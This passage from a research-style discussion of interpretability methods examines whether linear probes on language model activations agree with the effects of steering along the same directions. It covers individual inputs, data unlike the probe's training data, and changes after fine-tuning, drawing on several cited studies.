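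The main text gives no value of the index for any model. Hsieh and Lian hypothesize more broadly that the gap is especially large for culturally loaded concepts and for structures found only in certain languages. They call the case study a first test and not a confirmation, and add that a null result from nine models doesn't show that the two sets of neurons are equally useful.

### Single inputs

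A group average can show that a probe and a model diverge, but not on which inputs. The specific inputs matter more than the average to someone using a probe to monitor a model, because the probe has to be right about the input being checked.

In the medical example from *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the probe's confidence on an individual case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case. Sadeghi and Becker found a closer connection between a model's certainty and the effect of steering when they steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points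 on confident ones.

They then steered only the questions on which a probe predicted that the model couldn't produce a correct answer. This kept 65%, 84% and 95% of the effect on uncertain errors in the three models, so the probe had flagged most of the questions whose answers changed. But a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word separated uncertain errors from confident ones at least as well as the probe did. Random directions also changed uncertain answers more often than confident ones, though much less than the chosen direction did. Whether an output flips therefore depends partly on how confident the model is in its answer, and there is no reason to expect a probe for some other property to measure that.

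Both studies compare the effect of steering with the probe's output before the intervention. A joint count would also need the probe's output afterwards. It should then compare inputs on which the model had similarly strong preferences. Otherwise, when steering fails to change an answer that the model strongly prefers, it could look as though the model doesn't use the property.

### Data unlike the probe's training data

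A probe and a model can agree on familiar data for different reasons. For example, a probe for the subject's number might rely on the other noun in the sentence, while BERT relies on the subject. If a researcher changes "The boy that holds the key" to "The boys that hold the keys", both the probe's output and the verb BERT predicts change from singular to plural. If the researcher changes only the subject, to "The boys that hold the key", BERT's verb still becomes plural, but the probe's output stays singular. A researcher who tested only sentences in which both nouns change together would find perfect agreement.

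Researchers should therefore repeat the count on data in which correlated features vary separately, which can also help them check whether an apparent gap comes from the data. Sadeghi and Becker first trained their probes on one kind of text and tested steering on another. For sentiment, a direction between the best classifier and the difference between averages seemed to steer 27 to 56% better than the difference alone. When they used matching texts, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. The best directions for probing and steering still differed, so the texts explained only part of the original result. Because the study compared averages, it doesn't show whether a probe and a model stop responding together on unfamiliar inputs.

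### Further training of the model

A probe can stay accurate after further training even if the model stops using the information the probe reads. For example, fine-tuning only the layers above the probe doesn't change its readings. When fine-tuning changes the lower layers too, the readings can also become outdated.

Xun studied many stages of training but trained a new probe at each one, so the study doesn't test this. Zhang and colleagues partly tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, and its counterpart trained on images. The direction they found in the image-trained model also had a selective effect in the text model, with a score of 18.5. So a direction can affect the output both before and after such training. But they applied a direction from the later model to the earlier one, not the reverse, and they measured its effect on the output without tracking a probe's response.

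Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between unrelated models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a direction still steers a changed model just because a probe still detects the property.

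A direct test would keep the probe, the inputs and the intervention fixed, and repeat the joint count after fine-tuning. Suppose the probe in the invented example still flips on 720 sentences, but the number of those on which the output also flips falls from 120 to 20. The output then flips in 2.8% of the cases where the probe does, down from 16.7%. If instead the probe flips on far fewer sentences while the output flips as often as before, the more likely explanation is that the old probe no longer reads the property correctly. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model would help to check this.
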